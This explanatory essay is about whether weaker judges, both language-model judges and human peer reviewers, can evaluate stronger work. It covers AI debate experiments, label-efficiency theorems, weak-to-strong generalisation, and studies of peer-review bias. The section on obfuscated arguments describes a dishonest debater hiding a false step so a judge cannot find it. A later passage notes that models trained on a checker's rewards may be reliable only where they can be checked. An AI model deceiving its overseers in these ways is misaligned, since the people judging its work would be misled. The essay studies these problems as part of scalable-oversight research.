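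They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. They measured the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising correct answers and for recognising wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. If it rejected half of the wrong answers and still accepted every correct one, its macro-F1 would rise to 0.78.

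The table shows the gain from adding a critic, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked something itself, first with the proposer alone and then with a critic.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Solved alone (strong model, judge) | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge checks for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
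| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The changes for the last two pairs are too small to distinguish from zero. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt.

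Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected hardly changed.

Opus 4.5, by contrast, tended to reject correct solutions when it saw an answer with no arguments. The largest change in its verdicts with debate was that it accepted more of these solutions. So debate may reduce false alarms as well as misses, although the experiment didn't separate unusual correct solutions from ordinary ones.

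### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairs that benefited and the pairs that didn't. One was whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic had no real advantage over a judge that only read the answer. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at finding them, so that alone wasn't enough for a pair to benefit.

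The other difference was whether the judge checked what the critic said. The judge gpt-oss-20B checked much less once it had a critic's opinion to read, and it tended to summarise the critic's objection and treat it as evidence. The successful judges tested the objection, for instance by running a suggested input through the program.

Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pair, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Elasky and colleagues present the pattern as a hypothesis, and five pairs can't support much more than that.

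Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. The successful judges reached the same verdict without further rounds of argument in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer who only needs a verdict can therefore save money by asking for one critique. Longer debates might still help in training, which the experiment didn't test.

With a critic, the successful judges came within three points of the critic's macro-F1. They had more or less acquired the critic's ability, so the critic limited how well they could judge. If the critic can't recognise an unfamiliar improvement either, there is little reason to expect debate to help the judge do so.

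### How many labels can a weak judge save?

A developer without a better critic might use a weak judge and correct its mistakes with a few reliable labels. The correction is necessary because a weak judge can rank stronger models in exactly the reverse order.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and 5 others right, so its true score is 85. Model B gets those 80 and 15 others right, so its true score is 95. If the tester uses the judge's answers as the key, the extra correct answers are marked wrong, and A scores 95 while B scores 85. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if the models correctly answer every question the judge does.

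Real models don't overlap so neatly. When Llama 3 70B's answers, which were 79% accurate, served as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, they scrambled the ranking of the ten best models but didn't fully reverse it.

To correct the bias, the judge scores every answer and people label a random sample. The tester measures the average difference between the two on the sample and subtracts it from the judge's overall average. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, n labels are worth only as much as

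n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better when each verdict is simply right or wrong.

Their main theorem limits ρ. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are correct, and a the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct. If

½ ≤ a ≤ b,

then ρ² is at most ½, so the judge can at best double the value of the labels. This holds however accurate the judge is, as long as the model is at least as accurate.

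A made-up example with 1,000 answers helps to show why.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 810 (p) | 90 (q) |
| Wrong answer | 30 (r) | 70 (s) |

The model is right p + q = 900 times, and the judge is right p + s = 880 times. If a judge is no more accurate than the model, s is no larger than q, so at least half of the answers the judge rejects are correct. If all we know about an answer is that such a judge rejected it, the answer is at least as likely to be right as wrong.

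The limit on ρ follows from this. If the judge's verdicts tend to go with the truth, then

ρ² ≤ p/(p+q) × p/(p+r) × s/(r+s) × s/(q+s).

None of the four fractions exceeds 1, and the last is at most ½ because s is no larger than q. The assumption that a is at least ½ covers judges whose verdicts tend to go against the truth. In the example, ρ² is about 0.24, so 100 labels with the judge are equivalent to about 132 without it.

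Dorner and colleagues found similarly modest savings on real benchmarks. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Savings were also modest in Li's coding experiment, where the judges' scores narrowed an interval by 5%, equivalent to adding about 11% more labels.

The theorem applies to estimating a model's average score, not to judging a particular answer. It also assumes that judging a task is about as hard as doing it, which is often untrue. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. A critic that makes the judge more accurate could therefore reduce the number of labels needed.

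Another way around the theorem is to accept some bias. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the judge's error rates together with the model's score, but only allow error rates that are plausible given the labelled sample. This lowered the squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that also grouped answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more labels. That is a meaningful saving in labelling, but people still have to supply reliable labels for the model being evaluated.

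### A student that outdoes its teacher

Developers can also train a strong model on a weak model's labels. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2. GPT-4 ended up more accurate than GPT-2, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation, but less accurate than when it trained on the correct labels.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that, under certain conditions, the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree:

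student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement.

Error here means the average squared difference from the truth, and disagreement means the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's.

For example, suppose three identical bags each weigh 5 kg. The teacher estimates 4, 6 and 8 kg, so its mean squared error is (1 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 3.67. The student already treats the bags as identical, so it can give only one weight for all three. The weight that best fits the teacher's labels is 6 kg. The student's mean squared disagreement with the teacher is then (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67. Its own error is 1, which equals the teacher's error minus the disagreement.

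The proof treats each possible set of answers as a point, so that squared error becomes squared distance. Training moves the student to the reachable point nearest the teacher. If the reachable points form a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) and the truth lies inside it, then the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

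In experiments with artificial data and three sets of chemical measurements, the gain roughly matched the disagreement. The theorem covers numerical predictions with squared error, not right-or-wrong verdicts. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* studies such verdicts in a simplified setting where the teacher's labels are close to random guesses.

Now suppose the bags really weigh 4, 6 and 8 kg, so the teacher is right. A student that wrongly treats the bags as identical will still answer 6 kg for each. The disagreement is still 2.67, but this time all of it is the student's error.

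Charikar and colleagues saw the same reversal when they swapped the two models' roles. With the better model as teacher, disagreement measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The reversal also occurred when they gave both models too little data in the first stage of training, because the larger network then learned a worse representation of the problem than the smaller one, making the supposedly strong student the weaker model.

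Disagreement therefore signals improvement if the student's representation of the problem fits the truth better than the teacher's, and error if it fits worse. A tester trying to find out which model is better can't assume that the student's representation fits better.

Agreement can also be misleading. In the first example, the student removed the teacher's inconsistency but kept its tendency to guess too high. A strong student can learn a judge's bias toward bullet points in the same way, and the two will then agree about answers that both overrate.

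### Errors the judge couldn't have fixed

A judge seems worse at recognising improvements it couldn't have made itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash planted errors in another model's answers to 500 hard questions, for instance by reversing a condition in a program. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers, with and without a note explaining what to fix.

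Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked cases where the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, repaired the error with the note but not without it. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between the two versions. Gemini chose the repaired one 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error unaided, but only 72.2% when it had needed the note.

Some of that gap may exist because certain errors are hard for any judge to notice. A language model also graded whether the repairs had worked, although its grades agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of these answers.

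How an error is presented to the judge may also matter. When the original and damaged answers differed only by the planted error, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the original at least 96% of the time. But when it compared two full revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which had fixed the error, it chose the correct one 54.6% of the time. Those cases were harder, since Gemini 3 Flash had needed the note in all of them. Revisions also change the style, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that this distracted the judge. An objection that isolates the error might help, which would fit the success of a single critique in the debate experiment.

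### Training the judge as well

If the judge's ability limits what it can recognise, one option is to keep improving the judge. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains three models in turn. A challenger writes tasks that are difficult for the solver, the solver learns to get high scores from the judge, and the judge learns from pairs of the other models' answers.

Training the judge on its own verdicts would teach it little, so its training labels come from how the answers were produced. Chu and colleagues assume that the solver's answer is better than the challenger's, because only the solver trains to answer well. They also assume that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt. The second kind of pair matters most here, because the judge sees work beyond what the solver can currently produce in one attempt.

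Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. It preferred the solver's answer in 87.9% of the first round's pairs, falling to about 66% as the tasks got harder. It preferred the assembled answer in only 21.1% of the first round's pairs, so most of those labels probably trained the judge to prefer the worse answer. That share rose above 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

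Even so, training the judge helped. The solver improved for all ten rounds when the judge kept learning, whereas with a fixed judge it improved at about the same pace for three rounds and then levelled off. The solver with the learning judge finished 1.7 points higher than the one with the fixed judge on tasks with checkable answers, and 4.4 points higher on open-ended tasks. The gain on checkable tasks is smaller but more convincing, because language models also score open-ended benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and could favour the same kinds of answers as the judge.

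These results don't yet show that a judge can still evaluate a model that has become stronger than it. In the main comparison, the judge started as an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, while the solver had 4 billion. The labels could also cause false alarms, because if the challenger finds a better answer by an unusual route, the judge learns to prefer the solver's answer.

### Obfuscated arguments

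Debate relies on someone finding the flaw in a bad argument. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments with human debaters and judges in which this often failed. On physics questions, a dishonest debater could defend a wrong answer with a long argument in which only a few steps were false. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither debater knew where the mistakes were. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

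They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a very large number known not to be prime but whose factors nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and so has no prime factors at all. At least one claim must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one to attack could use that ability to find the factors.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, since proving that a number isn't prime is clearly much easier than factoring it. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

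Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge has time to check 20 at random. The judge has a 2% chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise, all 20 steps are correct, as they would be in a sound argument. The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. The judge therefore can't use this objection to reject obfuscated arguments without also rejecting genuine discoveries.

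An obfuscated argument is also a stable exploit, since reformatting or paraphrasing leaves the false step in place.

An honest expert can't always avoid the problem by giving a simpler argument. Experts often rely on concepts and intuitions that took years to acquire, and justifying these to a layperson may take far more steps than the expert used. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be short in a form a model can check but impossibly long in a form a person can check. The debaters then have to explore only part of the long version, so a dishonest debater can hide a mistake in the rest.

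Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial solution in which one model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover must then dispute one of these probabilities by saying whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the original form of debate, a dishonest debater benefits when nobody can find the flaw in its argument. Here the estimator can give low probabilities to doubtful claims, and it wins unless the prover can show that one of those probabilities is wrong.

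They prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims don't change the conclusion much. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem, and the current version corrects this.

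The stability condition rules out some correct arguments. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, all of which must hold. If the estimator lowers the probability of each step from 100% to 99% and treats the steps as independent, the probability of the whole proof falls from 100% to 37%. The probability of a conclusion with several independent lines of support would fall much less.

The prover needs only one stable way to present its case, but for some problems it may not be able to find one. The protocol then rejects even a correct argument, because it can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, but it causes a false alarm when the argument is for a genuine, unfamiliar improvement that rests on a long chain of delicate steps.

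Elasky and colleagues say that this analysis doesn't directly apply to their simpler form of debate. Their coding tasks also make many flaws easy to point out, because a single failing input shows that a program is wrong. There may be no similar way to show that a long scientific argument is wrong, and a critic who can only say that something seems wrong gives the judge nothing to check.

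## What does peer review show about judging unconventional work?

Scientific journals and funding agencies face much the same problem as a judge marking a stronger model. They ask experts to assess work that is supposed to go beyond what experts already know, usually before anyone has confirmed it. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 experiments on peer review and describes peer review as evaluating new knowledge on the basis of existing knowledge. Some of these experiments are effectively invariance tests, in which researchers changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the author's name, and checked whether the verdict changed.

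### New names on old papers

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, took 12 published articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, each from a different leading journal. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors or reviewers recognised three of the articles. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, and 16 of the 18 referees advised against publication, often because of "serious methodological flaws".

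The rejections could have happened without any prejudice against unknown authors. These journals rejected about 80% of all submissions, and if each of the nine papers had that chance of rejection, at least eight would be rejected about 44% of the time. But the result makes it very unlikely that the journals would normally have accepted these papers again. If each paper had had a 60% chance of a second acceptance, eight or more would be rejected less than 1% of the time. So either the names mattered a great deal or the first acceptances depended a lot on luck.

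Boudreau adds other explanations. The papers had aged by the time of the second review, and a reviewer who suspected a duplicate might have advised rejection without saying why. The invented institutions' odd names may also have hurt the papers more than the name of an ordinary unknown university would have. Peters and Ceci had planned a second half of the experiment, resubmitting rejected papers under famous names, but they had to stop after editors found out. Without it, the study lacks the kind of comparison group that made the Chicago retests convincing.

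Even a perfect version of the experiment wouldn't show which verdict was wrong. The flaws may have been real, and the first reviewers may have missed them because they trusted the authors.

In a much larger experiment, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022, *Nobel and novice*) isolated the effect of the author's name. They used a paper that the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith had written with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known young researcher, and randomly assigned 3,299 potential reviewers to five conditions that differed in whose name they saw and when. Of those who reviewed the paper, 23% recommended rejection when only Smith's name appeared, 48% when no name appeared, and 65% when only Inoua's name appeared.

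Everyone reviewed the same paper, so its age and quality can't explain the difference. Reviewers can reasonably give a famous author's name a little weight, because the author's record is some evidence that the unreported parts of the work are sound, so we can't treat the 48% as the correct answer. But a 42-point gap seems far too large to justify this way, although it comes from a single paper.

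### How much do reviewers disagree anyway?

As with language-model judges, a tester needs to know how much reviewers' verdicts vary when the work hasn't changed. In a 1981 study that Boudreau describes, new panels rated 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already decided on. The new average ratings correlated with the old ones at about 0.60 to 0.66, and the funding decision would have changed for 25% to 30% of the proposals.

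A 2018 study of individual reviewers found even less agreement. It gave 25 cancer research proposals to 43 experienced reviewers, whose scores depended more on the reviewer than on the proposal. Differences between proposals explained an estimated 0% of the variation in scores, with an upper limit of 14%. All 25 proposals had won funding, some only after revision, so there may have been little difference in quality for the reviewers to find. Boudreau concludes that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. If so, reviewers may struggle to pick out an exceptional paper from several strong ones.

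### The same methods with different results

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) recruited 75 reviewers from a journal of behaviourist psychology and sent each a version of a short paper, keeping the methods fixed and changing the results. The paper described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for solving puzzles makes them less interested in puzzles afterwards. Behaviourists, who favoured using rewards to change behaviour, generally denied that it does.

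In one version, the rewarded children stayed the most interested. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of two curves, so that the same experiment contradicted the behaviourist view. A third version had no results, and two more had ambiguous results with opposite interpretations. He received 67 reviews, with ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Average rating | Results support reviewers' view | Results contradict it | No results |
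|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The reviewers rated the same methods 1.8 points lower when the results were unwelcome. Ambiguous results received the lowest average recommendations, 0.5 and 1.4, and the interpretation of those results made no detectable difference.

Because of a typing mistake, the paper said that eight children had been divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results showed 12 children. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who read the welcome results pointed out the problem, compared with 10 of the 14 who read the unwelcome ones.

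The critical reviewers were therefore right about a real error, which the sympathetic ones mostly missed. A biased evaluator can find real faults in unconventional work by looking harder for them than it would in conventional work, since almost any long piece of work contains some. A tester who checked only whether each objection was correct would find nothing wrong with these reviewers.

The study's groups were small, and reviewers of the same version agreed so little (0.03 for methods, where 1 is perfect agreement) that a few harsh reviewers in one group could have affected the averages. Boudreau also points out that some reviewers may have welcomed results that Mahoney assumed they would dislike.

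Later work supports the general finding, though not necessarily the size of the effect. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, reports that Emerson and colleagues sent 210 reviewers two versions of a medical trial that differed only in whether the treatment had an effect. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version, rated its methods higher and found fewer errors in it. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes another study, which found that the preference exists but isn't huge.

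### Can a result count against its own method?

Mahoney argued that results shouldn't affect a reviewer's opinion of the methods. But a surprising result can be a good reason to suspect a hidden fault. If a student's experiment seems to show that energy isn't conserved, the teacher is right to check the wiring.

Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure of a theory and thinks that one experiment in ten has a hidden flaw that makes its result a coin toss. A sound experiment then contradicts the theory 5% of the time, while a flawed one does so 50% of the time. If the result contradicts the theory, the probability of a flaw is

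(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%.

If the result supports the theory, the same calculation gives about 6%. The reviewer has good reason to trust the second experiment much more, even though both papers describe identical methods.

This reasoning depends on the 95% being accurate. If the theory is wrong, the reviewer will reject the experiments that could have corrected it. Similarly, an evaluator is right to distrust a model's strange answers if the evaluator understands the task correctly, but a better model's improvements are most useful where that understanding is wrong.

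### Planted errors and language-model reviewers

Researchers have also tested reviewers with changes that should lower their opinion of a paper. In a 1998 study that Boudreau discusses, a medical journal sent 262 reviewers an invented paper with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers who returned a report failed to mention 68% of the major errors. In another 1998 study, reviewers mentioned about two of the eight errors that editors had added to a genuine paper.

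Boudreau objects that reviewers may notice errors without listing them, and only 15 of the 203 recommended accepting the invented paper. But the journal didn't send anyone a version without the errors, so we don't know how much the errors affected the reviewers' recommendations.

In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o damage 508 papers in three ways. The papers had all been accepted by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. GPT-4o then reviewed both the original and damaged versions. The table shows the average change in its scores. The overall score is on a scale of 1 to 10, and the others are on a scale of 1 to 4.

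| Damage | Contribution | Soundness | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated claims of novelty | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Key details of the methods removed | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Typos and disorganised text | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

Removing key methods left the soundness score unchanged. It lowered the presentation score by a statistically significant amount, but the average fall rounds to zero. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o sometimes treats missing methods as a presentation problem. This is partly reasonable, since a paper without these details is also less clear, but the soundness score should have fallen too.

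Typos didn't affect GPT-4o's scores for contribution and soundness, which the researchers count in its favour. But GPT-4o also barely reacted to missing methods, so this stability means little by itself.

Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4o an editor-like role, in which it read the paper, the reviews and the authors' reply. Here the damage raised the overall score. With the conference's review template, exaggeration and typos each raised it by 0.47, and missing methods raised it by 0.48. Such different kinds of damage are unlikely to have almost the same effect, so the cause was probably something they shared. GPT-4o had rewritten all the damaged papers, and Li and colleagues suggest that it prefers its own text. They could check this by having it rewrite the papers without damaging them.

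The GPT-4o editor also relied heavily on other reviewers' verdicts when it gave only an overall score. Changing one favourable recommendation to a strong rejection lowered that score by 1.65 points, compared with just 0.01 when the editor first scored each aspect of the paper. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave mostly similar results. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

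None of these experiments varied how unconventional the work was. That is difficult because, as Boudreau points out, nobody can make a real proposal more novel while keeping everything else about it the same.

The closest attempt is *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues. They helped run a grant competition at an American medical school, with 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 medical researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing the applicants' names.

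A librarian described each proposal with keywords from a standard medical list. Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each reviewer was to a proposal's topic by comparing these keywords with those of the reviewer's own publications. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature.

Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. The difference between the closest and the most distant reviewers was about one point. Because reviewers were assigned at random, closeness must have caused the lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists see more problems.

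A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. In a model that assumes a linear effect, the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points below the least novel one. That estimate comes from the 689 reviews of proposals from inside the university, for which more information about the authors was available.

So knowing less about a field made reviewers more generous, while an idea that was new to everyone made them harsher. A weak judge could likewise be too lenient with a stronger model's ordinary answers and too strict with its most original ones. This may be why the evidence on judges and stronger models was mixed.

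Adding more reviewers probably wouldn't help. Reviewers' scores varied no more for novel proposals than for others. If novelty only made proposals harder to assess, the scores should have varied more, and averaging would reduce the error. Reviewers' closeness to the topic didn't change the effect of novelty either.

However, Boudreau and colleagues can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average. Most strange ideas fail, so a low score may be a fair prediction. To find out whether reviewers underrate such work, we need to know what happened to it later.

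### What happened to the rejected papers

*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Of these, 808 were eventually published, many by other journals after being rejected. The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, and editors had rejected 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

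The journals accepted only about 6% of submissions, and a lottery with that acceptance rate would have rejected all 14 papers about 42% of the time. The rejections therefore don't show a prejudice against outstanding work, but they do suggest that the journals were not very good at recognising it, because a capable evaluator should accept the very best papers far more often than a lottery would.

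Reviewers judged the rest better, and in the same data, papers they scored lower later received fewer citations. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected papers later received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Scores are less informative about which work will be among the most cited. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, reports that the best-scoring funded proposals were only twice as likely as those at the 10th percentile to lead to a paper in the most-cited 0.1%, and considers this a weak relationship.

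Citations measure influence, which isn't the same as quality, and authors may improve a paper after a rejection. But this evidence suggests that an evaluator can be right about most work and still miss the best of it, and a developer who checks only the evaluator's average accuracy would not notice.

### Evidence that journals like novelty

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found that 49 journals in the life and physical sciences were more likely to accept more novel manuscripts, even among manuscripts that reviewers liked about equally. They counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that papers rarely cite together.

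Several differences could reconcile this with the grant competition. An unusual mix of references is a milder kind of novelty than a pair of topics that nobody has ever combined. Mild novelty helped in the grant competition too, so reviewers could favor novelty overall but still penalize the most extreme cases. Journal reviewers can also see a study's results, which grant reviewers have to imagine. And journal editors, who make the final decision, may offset some of the reviewers' caution if they prefer the more novel of two papers that reviewers liked equally.

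Authors also choose what to submit. In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, Armstrong (1982) used research on journals to derive an "author's formula", under which authors should avoid important problems, surprising results and challenges to existing beliefs. If authors follow such advice, the strangest work may never reach a journal, and the novel manuscripts that are submitted may be unusually good.

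A higher acceptance rate doesn't rule out a penalty for novelty. If 60% of novel manuscripts deserve acceptance and 40% get it, while 30% of ordinary ones deserve it and 30% get it, journals accept novel work more often but still underrate it. Likewise, the low scores in the grant competition don't prove that reviewers were unfair. Neither study measured quality independently, so even if both are right about the scores, they don't settle whether reviewers penalise novelty.

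### The experimenters' regress

In new areas of science, it may be impossible to check an evaluator against the truth, because the evaluator is the only way anyone has to find out what is true. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenters' regress in *Changing Order* (1985).

His main example was the search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In the late 1960s, the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars were picking them up. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Their detectors were faulty if waves as strong as Weber reported were arriving, and his was faulty if they weren't. Physicists couldn't tell which detector was good without knowing whether the waves were there, and they needed a good detector to find that out.

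Collins argued that experiments alone can't break this circle. In his account, physicists reached agreement partly through persuasion, reputation and judgments about what was plausible.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that scientists can calibrate an instrument by testing it on something they already understand. For example, a physicist can point a new spectrometer, which measures the wavelengths of light, at glowing hydrogen. If it shows hydrogen's known lines at the right wavelengths, that is good evidence that it will also measure an unknown source correctly.

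Weber's critics similarly fed artificial pulses of energy into the detectors and found that their way of analysing the data picked up the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real gravitational waves might have a different shape that his method was better at detecting. Collins took this as a sign that calibration has to assume the point in dispute, because it treats the artificial pulse as a good substitute for the unknown signal.

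Franklin answers that the critics had other evidence. They also ran Weber's method on their own data and still found no waves. Weber had reported simultaneous signals in his detector and another group's, but the groups had recorded their times differently, so the signals were really more than four hours apart. His analysis had found coincidences where there couldn't be any, which made it unreliable whatever gravitational waves look like.

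Franklin seems right about Weber. The four-hour mistake worked like a planted error, because it eliminated any real coincidence and Weber's method still detected one. People could see the problem without knowing whether gravitational waves existed.

### How far does calibration reach?

A physicist who has calibrated a spectrometer on hydrogen can trust its readings of an unknown star because, according to well-tested theory, the instrument handles light of a given wavelength the same way whatever the source. The calibration wouldn't show whether the instrument could measure X-rays.

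By the time of LIGO, a pair of American gravitational-wave observatories, physicists had the theory that Weber's critics lacked. They had calculated what the waves from two colliding black holes should look like. In 2010, a small group secretly moved LIGO's mirrors to imitate such a signal. The rest of the team detected it and prepared a paper before learning it was a test. When LIGO recorded a real signal in 2015, the team already had good reason to trust its ability to recognise one.

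No comparable theory describes how a language model or a human expert judges a proof. Marking a thousand standard proofs correctly is good evidence that a judge will mark the next one correctly, but much weaker evidence that the judge will correctly mark a proof that uses a new method, because the judge may have learned to recognise the standard form. DeepSeek-V3 had this problem in QEDBENCH. Calibration can even do harm when the new cases differ. In one example, labels from older coding agents made the estimates for newer ones less accurate.

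A tester can extend calibration somewhat by choosing test cases that are unfamiliar to the judge but not to the tester. For instance, specialists could supply correct proofs from an obscure field, along with versions that contain a subtle error. This would show how the judge handles work it doesn't understand, but a stronger model's proofs might be unfamiliar in a different way.

### Ramanujan's letter

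The checkable part of a piece of work can help an evaluator judge the rest. In January 1913, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras with little formal training. It contained pages of formulas, almost all without proofs.

Hardy later explained how he had judged them. He recognised a few as known results. He thought he could prove others, and he did prove some, with more trouble than he had expected. He said a third group, about continued fractions (fractions nested inside fractions without end), "defeated me completely". He thought they must be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false.

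Hardy was in effect calibrating his trust in Ramanujan, rather than in an instrument. The results he could check were correct and difficult, which made the others more credible. He also considered fraud, but decided that great mathematicians were more common than frauds of such incredible skill. This argument relies on base rates, as does the argument about how many high scores are exploits.

Hardy was mostly right, but the letter contained mistakes. One formula was supposed to give certain whole numbers exactly when rounded, and it doesn't, so a score for correctness alone would have counted it as a failure. But Hardy called it one of the most fruitful statements Ramanujan ever made, because it led to their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum.

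The same reasoning is riskier with a trained model. Ramanujan couldn't know which formulas Hardy would be able to check, so those formulas were a fair sample of his reliability. Training on a checker's rewards gives a model an incentive to be right only on problems the checker can verify, so its record on those problems may be weak evidence of its reliability on others. The sample would be fairer if the tester checked answers of a kind that had never earned the model a reward.

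### Mochizuki's proof

Experts can also be divided over work by someone with a good record. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling over 500 pages, that he said proved the abc conjecture. Other mathematicians took the claim seriously because he had already proved an important conjecture in a related field, but he had developed a theory so unfamiliar that very few could follow it.

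The conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c that have no common factor. The number r is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually r is larger than c, but for 1 + 8 = 9 the primes are 2 and 3, so r is 6. The conjecture says that for any exponent k above 1, c is larger than rᵏ in only finitely many cases.

In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two leading number theorists, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that one step, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, had a gap, and they didn't think small changes could repair it. They simplify the theory by treating certain copies of the same mathematical object as identical. Once the copies are matched up consistently, they say, the crucial inequality no longer gives any useful information.

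Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had removed the distinctions on which his proof depends. Their dispute is about an equivalence audit. Scholze and Stix believe that their simpler version preserves everything that matters, so its failure exposes a fault in the original. Mochizuki believes that the simplification broke a sound proof, which is one of the four ways a test can wrongly fail good work. To decide between them, one has to understand the theory well enough to know what matters in it.

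Peer review didn't settle the question. A journal of Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in 2021. An editorial committee that excluded him handled them, but many mathematicians gave the decision little weight because he was the journal's chief editor. Scholze repeated the objection in a published review. Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona has since tried to repair the argument in a different way, but neither Scholze nor Mochizuki accepted the attempt.

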